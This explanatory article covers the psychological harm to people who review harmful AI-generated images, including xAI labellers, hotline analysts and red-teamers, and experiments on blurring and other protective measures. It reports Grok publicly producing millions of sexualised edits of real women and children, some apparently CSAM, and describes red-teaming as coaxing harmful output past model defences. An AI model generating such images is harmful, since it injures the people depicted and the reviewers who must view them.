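Business Insider interviewed more than 30 current and former xAI workers for an investigation published in September 2025. Twelve said they had encountered sexually explicit material, including requests for CSAM, according to Republic World's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Faces New Controversy*. Some had seen AI-generated CSAM. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire* reports that workers were told to flag illegal outputs and isolate them so that they didn't influence later training, and that Grok rarely produced such material.

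Futurism's summary of this investigation, *Grok's Populi*, says all twelve workers regularly encountered explicit material, "including" AI-generated abuse images, but some of them may not have seen illegal images. The investigation also doesn't show that 40 per cent of xAI's labellers saw explicit material, because people with bad experiences may have been more willing to talk to a reporter.

The evidence of exposure is fairly strong, because two news organisations found it separately and the waiver is a company document. There is much less evidence of injury. Some workers said they left because of psychological strain, and one said the job required "a thick skin", but nobody has published clinical interviews or questionnaire scores for this group.

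### The Grok surge

On 31 December 2025, Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users of X, xAI's social network, were already asking Grok's public account to undress women and children in real photographs, and these requests multiplied after his post. Grok posted the results publicly, so anyone on X could see them before a moderator did.

In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They used one AI model to find pictures of women among 525,000 of the images and another to judge whether those pictures were sexual, then checked a selection by eye. They cautiously estimated that at least 41 per cent of all the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

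The figure of 3 million comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 11 days to 8 January. It classed about 65 per cent as sexualised, counting men and children as well as women. Its definition included people in underwear or swimwear, which means many of these pictures would be legal and fairly mild.

The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, about one in 200, and the centre used that rate to estimate a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds further uncertainty.

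The centre isn't neutral, because Musk sued it in 2023. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January. But other researchers got similar results. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of more than 20,000 Grok images showed people in minimal clothing, and that 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. If the 81 per cent also holds for images, about 43 per cent of the images showed women in minimal clothing, which is close to the New York Times figure.

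At DALL·E 2's preview rates, 4.4 million images would have led to at most 2,200 flags and 660 confirmed violations. The rules and definitions differ too much for an exact comparison, but a generator that edits real people's photographs and permits sexual content produces far more borderline material per image.

Most of the 3 million images probably never reached a reviewer. Checking all of them at ten seconds each would have taken about 95 people working eight hours a day throughout the surge. If X had known which 23,000 images showed children, checking those would have taken only about eight shifts, but reviewers would have seen almost nothing else during that time.

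X first responded officially on 3 January, blaming users for their prompts and promising to remove illegal content and suspend the accounts responsible, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). A person or software would then have to decide which pictures were illegal. On 8 January X restricted image creation to paying users, and the following week it said that Grok's account would no longer produce "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". It also declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation.

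Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". Neither X nor xAI responded to questions from the New York Times or detailed requests from the Washington Post. It is therefore not known how many of the images staff had to view or what support they had. xAI has since advertised for more safety staff, including someone to build models that detect and deal with abusive content.

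### Pictures without a hash

After a user posts a harmful image, content moderators are often the next people to deal with it. Siddiqui and colleagues report that X had usually relied on hash matching to find CSAM, but an AI-edited image wouldn't automatically trigger a match. X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could lead to illegal images, and had trouble finding out whom to contact at xAI.

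The Independent reports former employees' claims that AI-generated pornography overwhelmed the company's content moderators. The Post's longer article makes a narrower claim, that filters were "ill-equipped" for such material. Moderators probably have more work when filters fail, but neither article gives the size of their queue.

Platforms send suspected CSAM to a hotline such as NCMEC or Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF). The harm from not having a hash is clearest at this stage, because NCMEC's analysts view an image or video at least three times to confirm that it is CSAM before they share its hash with companies. Sharing the hash may then prevent thousands of further viewings.

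This works well for files that circulate for years. In 2025 companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images, of which 13.9 million were unique, so more than half were copies. A generator can produce any number of different pictures, many of which may never circulate. For those, the three viewings would not spare anyone a later one. If such pictures become common, the unique share should rise and hash matching will spare analysts less of the viewing.

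So far, generated images are a small part of the hotlines' work. The IWF dealt with 312,030 confirmed reports of abuse images in 2025, up from 291,730 the year before, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). About 1 per cent of the images it recorded as showing child sexual abuse were AI-generated (4,586 of 449,298), according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

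According to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026), IWF analysts assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, roughly 40 per cent more than in the whole of 2025. If the second half matches the first and the overall total stays the same, the AI-generated share of what analysts see will rise, but only to just under 3 per cent.

Video has grown faster, from 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. This is the IWF's widely quoted "260-fold increase", and it starts from a very low base. The AI-generated videos are also more extreme. *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (Jacques, 2026) reports that 65 per cent of them are in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 per cent of non-AI videos.

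All these counts may be too low, because they include only the material that analysts recognised as synthetic. Generated images used to look glossy, but many are now grainy and badly lit, like ordinary photographs. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) says that analysts often identify a fake only because they already know the victim it depicts. Knowing that an image is synthetic may or may not make it easier to bear, but it can't help analysts who think the image is real.

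People outside the company that made an image generator also have to look at some of its harmful images. Bloomberg Law's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the IWF, a British charity, said it had found criminal images of girls on the dark web that Grok had allegedly produced. The charity's analysts had to look at these images, even though they had no part in xAI's decisions about what Grok would make.

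Children also report images themselves through Report Remove, a service run by the IWF and the helpline Childline that lets under-18s ask for help with sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary photo editing rather than an image generator, but IWF analysts have to assess them either way.

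### What reaches the police

NCMEC received 1.5 million reports with some connection to generative AI in 2025, a number that greatly overstates the new work for police. About 1.1 million came from Amazon's training-data scans, and Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material, according to Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page divides up the rest, and these are the categories closest to image generation:

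| What users did | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Used AI to engage with or alter a CSAM file, with no text prompt in the report | more than 145,000 |
| Tried to generate CSAM by uploading a file and writing a prompt | more than 30,000 |
| Generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM | more than 7,000 |

Almost all of these 182,000 reports involved a file that the user already had, which fits OpenAI's explanation that uploads helped to increase its own numbers. Software can recognise known files, but a person still has to look at any altered version the generator made.

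Companies often leave NCMEC to work out which files are AI-generated. Between 2023 and 2025, its staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that sent files had marked only about 11,000. These 158,000 files were a small part of NCMEC's labelling work, which covered 14.6 million files in 2025 alone.

More than half of xAI's reports in 2025 lacked the detail needed to establish where the offence took place, so NCMEC couldn't refer them to a particular police force. An analyst could therefore view an illegal image knowing that no local investigator was likely to follow it up, which might contribute to moral injury. NCMEC says that xAI's reporting improved significantly in early 2026.

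When investigators see a realistic fake, they have to consider that a child may be in danger. They may have to examine the picture closely to find out whether the child exists. Sometimes the child does, and NCMEC counts more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated CSAM, many of whom knew the offender. IWF's *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM* (2026) describes investigators as overwhelmed. That may well be right, but the published figures are for reports and files rather than hours of viewing, so we can't tell from them how much of the load comes from image generators.

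Image generators can also increase the time investigators spend on real photographs. The IWF describes a "deepfake defence", in which an offender claims that genuine evidence of abuse was made by AI. Investigators may then have to re-examine images to show that the abuse took place.

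## Is it less harmful to view or provoke generated images than to review real ones?

Nobody has compared trauma in people who review generated images for a living with trauma in people who review real ones. In laboratory experiments, viewers find a distressing picture only a little less upsetting when they believe it is fictional. Reviewers who can't tell whether a picture is real may not get even this small benefit, and it may be little help to red-teamers, who have to think up the harmful picture themselves.

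### A picture without a victim

A wholly synthetic picture of a killing doesn't record a death, so there is no grieving family, and the reviewer doesn't have to wonder whether anyone could have stepped in. This could ease part of the burden on content moderators, who often never learn what happened to the person in an image. In Woodhams and Duran's model, real cases can also contribute to a belief that nowhere is safe, and an invented scene is weak evidence for that belief.

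But the reviewer has to know that the scene is invented. Red-teamers know because they have just prompted the generator for it. Data labellers who check a generator's output usually know too, unless a user could have uploaded a photograph. A content moderator or hotline analyst can receive the same picture with no sign of where it came from.

A reviewer who knows that a picture is generated may still find it hard to dismiss when thinking about where it came from. Somebody may have wanted it badly enough to keep asking for it, and some image generators were trained on a dataset that contained links to photographs of real abuse.

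### The same pictures with different labels

Psychologists can test how much it matters whether people believe a picture is real by showing them the same kind of picture under different descriptions. Makowski, Sperduti and colleagues (2019), in *Phenomenal, bodily and brain correlates of fictional reappraisal*, did this with 33 young adults. They told the participants that half the pictures showed real events and the other half came from film sets, with actors, make-up and computer effects. All the pictures actually came from one standard research collection, and a program assigned the descriptions at random. The unpleasant pictures included injuries, war and car crashes.

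Each participant saw 96 pictures, half of them unpleasant and half neutral. Before each picture, the word "real" or "simulation" appeared for three seconds, and the picture then stayed up for the same time. Participants rated how intense their emotion was and how negative it felt, and said whether they believed the label.

Participants rated unpleasant pictures 0.25 standard deviations less intense and 0.15 less negative when they believed the pictures were simulated rather than real. The content of the pictures had a much larger effect. Among pictures they believed were real, participants rated the unpleasant ones 1.05 standard deviations more intense and 1.61 more negative than the neutral ones. Among pictures they believed were simulated, they still rated the unpleasant ones 0.94 standard deviations more intense than the neutral ones.

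These ratings depend on what participants believed, which the researchers couldn't assign at random. Someone might have decided that a picture was fake because it hadn't upset them much. Two bodily measures are better evidence of cause and effect, because the randomly assigned description predicted them better than belief did. Participants had a weaker sweat response and a smaller late positive potential, a brain signal that grows with emotional arousal, when the description was "simulation".

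The heart rate evidence is less consistent. The heart tends to slow briefly when people see an unpleasant picture. In *Stimulus appraisal modulates cardiac reactivity to briefly presented mutilation pictures*, researchers told 24 students that pictures of injuries showed either real events or film scenes. Makowski and colleagues interpret these results as showing that a fictional description reduces the extra slowing, but in their own experiment hearts slowed more when the description was "simulation".

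Participants believed only about 70 per cent of the "real" labels on unpleasant pictures and about 57 per cent of the "simulation" labels, so a company that marks a picture as AI-generated can't assume that its reviewers will believe the label. In earlier experiments that Makowski and colleagues cite, the benefit also depended on the viewer's emotional state and capacity for mental control. An anxious or exhausted reviewer might therefore benefit less, although nobody seems to have tested this at work.

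Another experiment comes closer to clinical injury because it relates brain responses to symptoms of PTSD. In *Machine learning applied to fMRI patterns of brain activation*, researchers described pictures of wounds as either journalism or a make-up artist's work. But every participant saw pictures under both descriptions, so the experiment can't show whether believing the wounds were make-up would prevent symptoms.

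### Fictional scenes that come back

A rating given seconds after viewing a picture for three seconds is weak evidence about whether the picture caused psychological injury. Intrusive memories are better evidence, and fiction can cause them too. *Mechanisms through which sleep influences intrusive memories* describes an experiment in which volunteers watch about 12 minutes of film, consisting of a scene from a feature film and a road-safety advertisement. Both are staged, and volunteers learn what the distressing scenes contain before they watch. The researchers chose them because they still expect the scenes to cause intrusive memories.

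A computer-made scene can come to mind unbidden even when the viewer knows it is artificial. *A virtual reality paradigm as an analogue to real-life trauma* (Cuperus, Klaassen and colleagues, 2017) compared a distressing film with a virtual-reality scene. The film may have produced more emotional memories, perhaps because its content was worse, but the virtual scene seemed just as effective at producing vivid and intrusive ones.

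These experiments don't show that fiction causes PTSD. According to *Experimental trauma rapidly modifies functional connectivity*, symptoms after a distressing film in the laboratory last hours or days and decline within a week. But volunteers usually watch only one film, while a reviewer may see hundreds more pictures before the first memories have faded.

### Pictures that AI made

Experiments with AI-generated pictures are newer. Gilbert, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Responses to Naturalistic and AI-generated Affective Pictures*, took pictures from established research collections and used image generators to make a matching version of each. They showed both versions to 109 people, nearly all students, in two rounds with different participants. The unpleasant pictures included injuries, threatening people and disgusting scenes. The researchers didn't tell participants that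 any were AI-generated.

The table shows how strong the expected emotional effect was on each measure, where 0 means no effect and values near 1 mean a very strong one.

| Measure | Originals, round 1 | AI versions, round 1 | Originals, round 2 | AI versions, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How unpleasant people found the pictures | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| How intense their emotion was | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
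| Late positive potential | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Alpha waves, a brain rhythm that weakens with attention | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Pupil size | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Participants' ratings varied with the content of the AI pictures almost as much as with the content of the originals. Their bodies and brains usually reacted less strongly to the AI pictures, although the gap in pupil size was much smaller in the second round, when the pictures were larger and stayed on screen longer. Most of these measures compare neutral pictures with pleasant and unpleasant ones combined, so they show emotional response in general rather than distress.

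The reactions may have been weaker because the AI versions were less convincing, rather than because people felt safer with pictures that weren't real. The researchers used Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Cascade, which are old models by late 2026. *Beyond traditional stimuli*, which tests AI pictures meant to cause negative emotions, has a similar gap, because its researchers didn't systematically check whether participants knew that AI had made the pictures.

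Researchers varied the label in the three experiments reported in *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action*. Highly realistic AI pictures of disasters increased fear, sadness, despair and guilt. When viewers suspected or learned that AI had made a realistic picture, they also felt angrier and more resistant than when they took the same picture for a photograph. This was probably because they felt that a campaign was manipulating them, which a paid reviewer has less reason to feel.

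None of these experiments measured trauma in working reviewers. The participants were mostly volunteers who looked at a limited set of pictures, and none were followed through months of the work. The results give some reason to expect a single picture to hurt less if the viewer believes it is fictional, but they can't show how much difference that belief makes over a year of reviewing.

### When a reviewer can't assume that a picture is fake

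Thinking "this isn't real" can protect reviewers, but many can't safely rely on it. IWF analysts can't always tell a fake from a photograph. Assuming an image is real until there is good evidence otherwise is safer for any child in it, but may be worse for the analyst.

Some reviewers specialise in looking for that evidence. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) describes a team that includes someone whose video-editing skills help to "spot fakes". These specialists may have to study details that another reviewer would avoid.

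An edited photograph has a real victim even when the scene in it never happened. The person whose face or body it shows may be suffering as a result. xAI's labellers, for example, dealt with requests to "undress" people in photographs. Knowing that a picture was fake wouldn't let them conclude that nobody had been harmed.

Knowing that a picture is synthetic may therefore help a reviewer most when the picture shows an invented person, comes from a known source and needs no investigation. The pictures a red-teamer sees often meet those conditions, but those a hotline analyst sees often don't.

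### What 637 people wrote about generated pictures

The largest set of written reactions to harmful generated pictures comes from *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), a Google study of safety ratings. The researchers recruited 637 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They used 1,000 pairs of prompts and the pictures generated from them, taken from a public collection of attempts to draw out harmful pictures. Each person rated about 50 pairs and could add comments.

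Participants rated how harmful they found each pair and how harmful others would find it, on a scale from 0 to 4. They also gave reasons, such as violence, sexual content or stereotypes. They left 5,372 comments, about one for every six ratings. A third of the participants wrote none, while 90 people commented on more than 20 pairs each, so the comments overrepresent the people who commented most often.

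Participants mentioned fear more than any other emotion, using "scary" or similar words 233 times. Nearly half of these mentions were about pictures they had marked as violent. The next largest group was about pictures they had marked as not harmful, so a picture can frighten a reviewer even if it breaks no rule. Participants mentioned sadness 62 times and explicitly mentioned disgust 13 times. Some were angry about racist or sexist pictures, and others found some pictures funny or beautiful.

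These numbers are small compared with the total. At most, about one comment in 23 mentioned fear. But participants didn't have to comment, so we can't assume that those who didn't were unaffected.

Many of the comments are about faults that a photograph wouldn't have. Participants called some distorted faces and misplaced body parts "disturbing" or "weird", and one took a distorted face as a sign of pain. Others didn't consider a picture harmful just because it was clumsily distorted. Confusion came up in 168 comments. Better generators make fewer of these mistakes, which may remove one source of unease but also make violent scenes more convincing.

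Participants also reacted to the prompts. One picture showed a sleeping man covered in what looked like blood, although the prompt described it as red paint. This explanation reassured some participants, but others still judged the picture violent. In other cases, participants thought the prompt was worse than the picture. Someone who reviews both may therefore read a disturbing request even when the generator produces something harmless.

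On average, participants judged the pairs less harmful to themselves than to others. Men's scores averaged 0.77 for themselves and 1.13 for others, and women's averaged 0.98 and 1.21. The gap was larger among white participants (0.70 and 1.04) than among black participants (1.09 and 1.23). To check whether women's higher scores came from sexual and gender-related pictures, the researchers removed those pictures, and the difference between women and men stayed almost the same.

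The researchers asked participants how harmful they found the material, not whether it had harmed them, so the lower scores don't show that looking at the pictures was safe. They didn't measure PTSD, intrusive memories or sleep, and they didn't contact participants weeks later. Rating 50 pairs is also far less work than reviewing images full time. The comments are good evidence that generated pictures can cause fear and disgust, but not that they can cause psychological injury.

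### Asking for the harm yourself

Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teaming is a different kind of work from moderation because the tester takes part in making the harmful material, while a moderator only sees what someone else has posted. They call the tester's work "interactional labor".

Taking part could cause guilt or shame even when nobody suffers. Pendse and colleagues draw on the idea of moral injury and on the psychologist Tory Higgins's theory that distress comes from a gap between who people believe they are and who they want or ought to be. A tester who is good at thinking up abuse may wonder what kind of person that makes them. The paper refers to testers who worried about how "sinister" their imagination was.

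If the argument is right, knowing that a picture is synthetic would reduce only part of the distress. It may ease the shock of seeing the picture, but testers would still know they had asked for it.

Much of the support for the idea that causing harm can be worse than seeing it comes from other occupations. Pendse and colleagues cite studies in which American veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of PTSD than other veterans, even after the researchers adjusted for exposure to violence. They also cite research on slaughterhouse workers, who have higher rates of depression and anxiety as well as intrusive thoughts. But the veterans killed people and the slaughterhouse workers killed animals, whereas a red-teamer who requests a wholly synthetic picture hurts nobody.

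Actors are a closer match to red-teamers because they also play harmful people without doing real harm. Pendse and colleagues describe actors who confused a character's thoughts with their own, had nightmares about the character's traumas or developed symptoms like those they had performed. The paper doesn't show how common these cases are. Actors may also spend weeks playing one character, while a red-teamer can move between many brief roles.

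Some experimental evidence suggests that pretending can produce real stress. *The Paradox of Fiction Revisited* compares people's bodily responses to social rejection in improvised scenes and in real life, and finds them relatively similar. People who responded more strongly to one kind of rejection also tended to respond more strongly to the other in heart rate, muscle activity and brain signals, but not in skin conductance. However, social rejection is very different from writing requests for violent pictures.

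The most relevant experiment is a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's study of obedience. In the original, published in 1963, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. Mel Slater and colleagues replaced that person with a virtual character. According to Pendse and colleagues, participants showed bodily and behavioural signs of stress when they gave the shocks, although they knew the character wasn't real. The signs were weaker, but still present, when participants could communicate with the character only through text.

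This result answers the simplest objection to the argument, that people can't feel bad about harming something that doesn't exist. It doesn't show that the feeling lasts, because signs of stress during a task are not a psychological injury. The virtual learner also protested at what participants did, whereas an image generator only returns a picture. Red-teamers can also tell themselves that they are helping to prevent harm, which may make the work easier to justify.

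### What testers report

The direct evidence comes mainly from Zhang and colleagues, who surveyed 67 moderators, labellers and red-teamers in the summer of 2023 and interviewed 22. Nine of the people surveyed and seven of those interviewed did red-teaming. The researchers found that the better people were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. One person had to read white supremacist blogs to learn their style, then go through the material with colleagues.

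Another tester found it reassuring to use a prepared list of prompts, because they could think "okay, I didn't come up with this". The tester still saw what the model produced, so the relief seems to have come from not having written the prompts, which fits the idea of interactional labor.

The survey is much weaker evidence that red-teaming causes lasting symptoms. Participants rated their sleep at 3.46 out of 5 on average, between "fair" and "good". Nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts were rare, averaging 2.56 on a seven-point frequency scale. These averages combine all three types of work, so we can't tell from them whether red-teamers fared better or worse than moderators.

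Red-teaming is also hard to separate from the participants' other duties. Six of the seven red-teamers interviewed also labelled data, and three of those six also moderated content, so a tester's intrusive memory could have come from a real photograph seen the same week. Red-teamers also spent less time with the material, at a median of 15 hours a week and 1.5 hours at a stretch, while most people in the survey spent 30 to 40 hours a week. A typical week of red-teaming may therefore be no worse than a week of moderation, even if each hour is worse.

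Pendse and colleagues sometimes claim more than this evidence supports. They write that testers report symptoms of PTSD, citing the same survey and press accounts, but the survey did not include a full PTSD questionnaire or clinical interviews. They also misreport the 2024 online survey of moderators, giving the share with moderate-to-severe distress as 93.1 per cent when the survey's figure is 34.6 per cent.

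Pendse and colleagues quote Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who wrote in the Boston Globe in 2024 that red-teaming "takes a deep emotional toll". Selinger and Leong expected to remember one violent image for far too long. Their account can't show how many other testers have the same experience.

Anthropic measured its testers' well-being in several ways during a 2022 project, and Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that the testers felt positive about the work. The testers were trying to draw harmful answers out of language models, so they read text rather than looking at pictures. People who dislike such tasks may also be less likely to sign up or continue.

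The good and bad accounts can both be true. Getting round a model's defences can be an enjoyable puzzle, and one tester quoted by Pendse and colleagues compares it to a "strategic dance". Someone could enjoy the puzzle and still be upset by the resulting image. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need to assess testers before they start the work and again months later, and compare those who write their own requests with those who use prepared ones.

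### Testing for images that are illegal to make

Most red-teamers can't lawfully try to generate indecent images of children. In Britain it is a crime to make or possess an indecent photograph of a child, and the law treats a computer-made picture that looks like a photograph in much the same way. A tester who asks a generator for such a picture and gets one may have committed a crime. The law provides limited defences, including one for people who need to make the material to prevent or investigate crime, but a developer can't safely assume that routine testing qualifies.

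American federal law also covers generated pictures that are indistinguishable from photographs of child sexual abuse, and it has had no general exemption for safety testing. However, the US constitution gives some protection to material in which no real child appears, and in 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that only seemed to show minors. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) argues that a US ruling on AI-generated images wouldn't hold up in Britain. British investigators therefore can't set a realistic picture aside just because no child was involved in making it.

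These laws probably spare many testers from seeing the worst pictures. Zhang and colleagues interviewed one tester who had to generate material about "child endangerment", but the paper doesn't specify whether this was text or pictures. Developers can look for warning signs without making an illegal picture, for example by checking whether a model refuses written requests. But they can't directly confirm that the model is unable to produce CSAM. If it can, moderators and hotline analysts may be the ones who find out, after users have made the pictures.

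In November 2025 the British government proposed amending a bill then before Parliament to let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations such as the IWF to carry out this testing. It said experts would help design safeguards, including support for the testers' well-being. Parliament has since passed the bill as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 (2026)*.

Testing may not have begun, even though the Act has passed. Parts of an Act often take effect only when ministers bring them into force, and under the proposal each tester would also need authorisation. It is unclear whether anyone has received authorisation, and the ordinary offences still apply to anyone who hasn't. If the scheme works as the government described it, a small number of people will try to produce some of the most distressing images that a generator can make. They will know that the images are synthetic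 and that the work may protect children, but they will also have requested every image they see.

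## Which protective measures work when tested?

No published trial seems to have shown that any measure prevents lasting psychological injury in people who review images for a living. Researchers have mostly tested ways to make each viewing less distressing, such as blurring, and the benefits have been small or absent. There are good reasons to think that limiting how much people view would help more, but hardly anyone has tested this. Some treatments for intrusive memories and PTSD have worked for other people, but trials with reviewers are only beginning.

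### Blurring and removing colour

Meta lets moderators blur images or view them in greyscale. Less detail or colour should make a picture less shocking, but the moderator still has to see enough to judge it.

In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) tested several kinds of blur with workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each participant sorted nine pictures, some of them cartoons. Three were sexual, three violent and three harmless. One group saw unblurred pictures, and two groups saw a fixed blur, either medium or strong. The other three groups started with a strong blur that they could partly or fully remove. One could reduce it with a slider, one could click to uncover small areas permanently, and one could hover the mouse over an area to uncover it briefly.

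The table shows how accurately people sorted the pictures and how many thought the work would leave them drained or burned out if it were their job.

| Design | Accuracy compared with no blur | Would feel emotionally drained | Would feel burned out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% | 40% |
| Medium fixed blur | 11.5 points lower | 30% | 32% |
| Strong fixed blur | 26.9 points lower | 19% | 16% |
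| Slider | 4.5 points lower | 36% | 36% |
| Click to uncover | 1.6 points lower | 51% | 46% |
| Hover to uncover | 0.4 points higher | 18% | 21% |

Strong fixed blur made people much worse at the task. People who could hover over a blurred image to reveal it were about as fast and accurate as those who saw unblurred images, and their average exhaustion score was significantly lower. People who could adjust the blur with a slider reported significantly more positive feelings than the group with no blur, but none of the adjustable designs reduced negative feelings.

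The experiment's percentages imply that only 30 to 38 people tried each design, and that 12 of 30 expected to feel drained with no blur, compared with 7 of 38 with hovering. Participants were predicting how they would feel in a job they didn't have, based on about 15 minutes in the experiment.

Google researchers Karunakaran and Ramakrishan tested greyscale and blurred images on moderators doing their normal work (*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*). The moderators saw unaltered images for two weeks, then either greyscale (76 people) or blurred images (37 people) for another two. Positive feelings rose with greyscale and fell with blurring, which the moderators found frustrating. Neither change affected negative feelings. Because everyone saw the unaltered images first, the improvement with greyscale could be explained by an easier second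 fortnight or the hope that greyscale would help.

Psychologists at Flinders University in Australia published a stricter test in 2026. They randomly assigned 309 people, few of whom had moderation experience, to see the same 32 images unmodified, in greyscale or with a fixed blur. Twenty-four of the images were disturbing, showing subjects such as dead bodies, torture and cruelty to animals. Participants rated their mood and anxiety before and after the task. They then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind involuntarily.

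Anxiety and negative feelings rose by about the same amount in the unmodified, blurred and greyscale groups, and neither blur nor greyscale reduced intrusive memories. The blurred group had 42 per cent more intrusive memories than the unmodified group, although this could be chance. People in the blurred group said they had put a lot of effort into imagining the missing details, which might have cancelled out any benefit from not seeing them.

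In a second experiment, the Flinders researchers let 365 people choose an image format. Seventy per cent chose unmodified images, and half of those said they wanted to judge accurately. People who chose blur or greyscale had about as many intrusive memories as the others and found those memories slightly more distressing. People who are easily upset were probably more likely to want a softer picture and might have felt even worse without one, so this result doesn't show that the choice was useless.

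About two-thirds of those who chose greyscale said it had made the images less powerful, even though their anxiety rose as much as everyone else's. An employer who only asks moderators whether a tool helps could therefore overestimate its benefit.

The 2020 and 2026 experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Neither found that fixed blur reduced negative feelings. The clearest benefits in 2020 came from the slider and from hovering, which the Flinders researchers didn't test. They kept their blur light enough for people to recognise the pictures, whereas the strong fixed blur in 2020 sharply reduced accuracy. A fixed blur strong enough to protect people may be too strong for them to review images accurately.

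Google's results are harder to reconcile with the case for hovering. According to Das and colleagues, Google's moderators could also hover over a blurred image to see the original, yet their positive feelings fell. This may be because Google's version revealed the whole image at once rather than a small area. Or the extra mouse movement may be very annoying when repeated for thousands of pictures, even if it is no trouble for nine.

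### Imaginary glass and pictures of baby animals

Some guides for journalists who handle violent footage suggest imagining a sheet of bulletproof glass in front of the screen. In *No evidence of protection*, McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026) tested this advice on 202 people, using a similar set of 32 images. They randomly assigned 100 people to imagine the glass and reminded them three times during the task.

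The glass group averaged 9.4 intrusive memories in five minutes, compared with 9.9 in the control group. Anxiety rose from about 9 to about 14 in both groups, on a scale from 6 to 24. The glass didn't reduce negative feelings either, or make people feel further away from the images.

The paper's title is a little stronger than its results. Among people who had intrusive memories, those in the glass group rated them as less vivid (4.8 against 5.6 on a seven-point scale), less unwanted and less intrusive. The memories were also slightly less distressing, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. McDonough and colleagues conclude that nobody should recommend the technique to moderators. This seems sensible while there is so little evidence, especially if an employer might offer it instead of something better. But the result for vividness is worth testing again.

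Other ways of creating mental distance may work better. The same paper cites an analysis of 100 studies in which distancing reduced emotional reactions by about half a standard deviation. Those studies covered many situations, such as recalling a painful personal memory, so they are only indirect evidence that distancing would help reviewers.

Pleasant pictures during breaks may have made some people feel worse in one study. In *Awe Versus Aww*, Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022) recruited 387 people, nearly all of whom had moderated online content. Participants judged offensive social media posts and had a 30-second break after every 20. During the breaks, one group saw baby animals, another saw beautiful landscapes and a third saw only the words "Take a break!"

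Among moderators with more than two years' experience, emotional distress was 0.64 standard deviations higher with breaks that showed pictures of baby animals, and 0.77 higher with breaks that showed landscapes, than with plain breaks. Less experienced moderators showed no clear difference. Cook and colleagues suggest that the pictures reminded experienced moderators of the innocence they were trying to protect, but they didn't test this explanation.

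These results are weak evidence against using kittens to help moderators during breaks. A survey design error prevented proper random assignment, so participants chose one of three links that differed only in their option number. The researchers measured distress only at the end, so the groups could have differed from the start. The posts were also text rather than images, and very few participants moderated full time.

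*Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* reports the opposite result for video. Placing positive videos between the harmful ones and turning footage into cartoons both significantly reduced negative emotions. These were among six techniques tested in an online experiment and two smaller user studies. Both findings could be right, because a pleasant video in the queue may work differently from a pleasant picture that interrupts a rest.

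### What one session can show about years of work

An experiment with mock moderators can isolate the immediate effect of one change, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much beforehand. The Flinders images were unpleasant enough to test a remedy, since about three-quarters of participants had at least one intrusive memory within minutes. If blurring a picture doesn't make it less upsetting under these conditions, there is less reason to expect it to protect a moderator with a full queue and a quota.

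A one-session experiment can't show whether a measure prevents PTSD, because symptoms must last more than a month for a diagnosis. Flinders participants also saw only 24 disturbing images. If Telus's estimate is right, a moderator could see about twice that many in one shift and around 10,000 in a year. The experiments also left out video, as well as CSAM, which researchers couldn't lawfully show to volunteers.

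Experience may also change how people respond. In the break experiment, the apparent harm occurred only among experienced people, so a study of beginners would have missed it. Only about 6 per cent of participants in the Flinders blurring experiments had ever worked as moderators.

A failure to find a benefit also leaves room for small effects, which could add up over years. The 95 per cent confidence intervals show how large a reduction in intrusive memories each experiment could have missed:

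- Fixed blur: from 6 per cent fewer to 112 per cent more
- Greyscale: from 25 per cent fewer to 69 per cent more
- Imaginary glass: from 36 per cent fewer to 44 per cent more

Blurring therefore probably didn't prevent many intrusive memories, at least in the first few minutes. But greyscale or the imaginary glass could have prevented a quarter of them without the researchers being able to tell.

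### Resilience programmes

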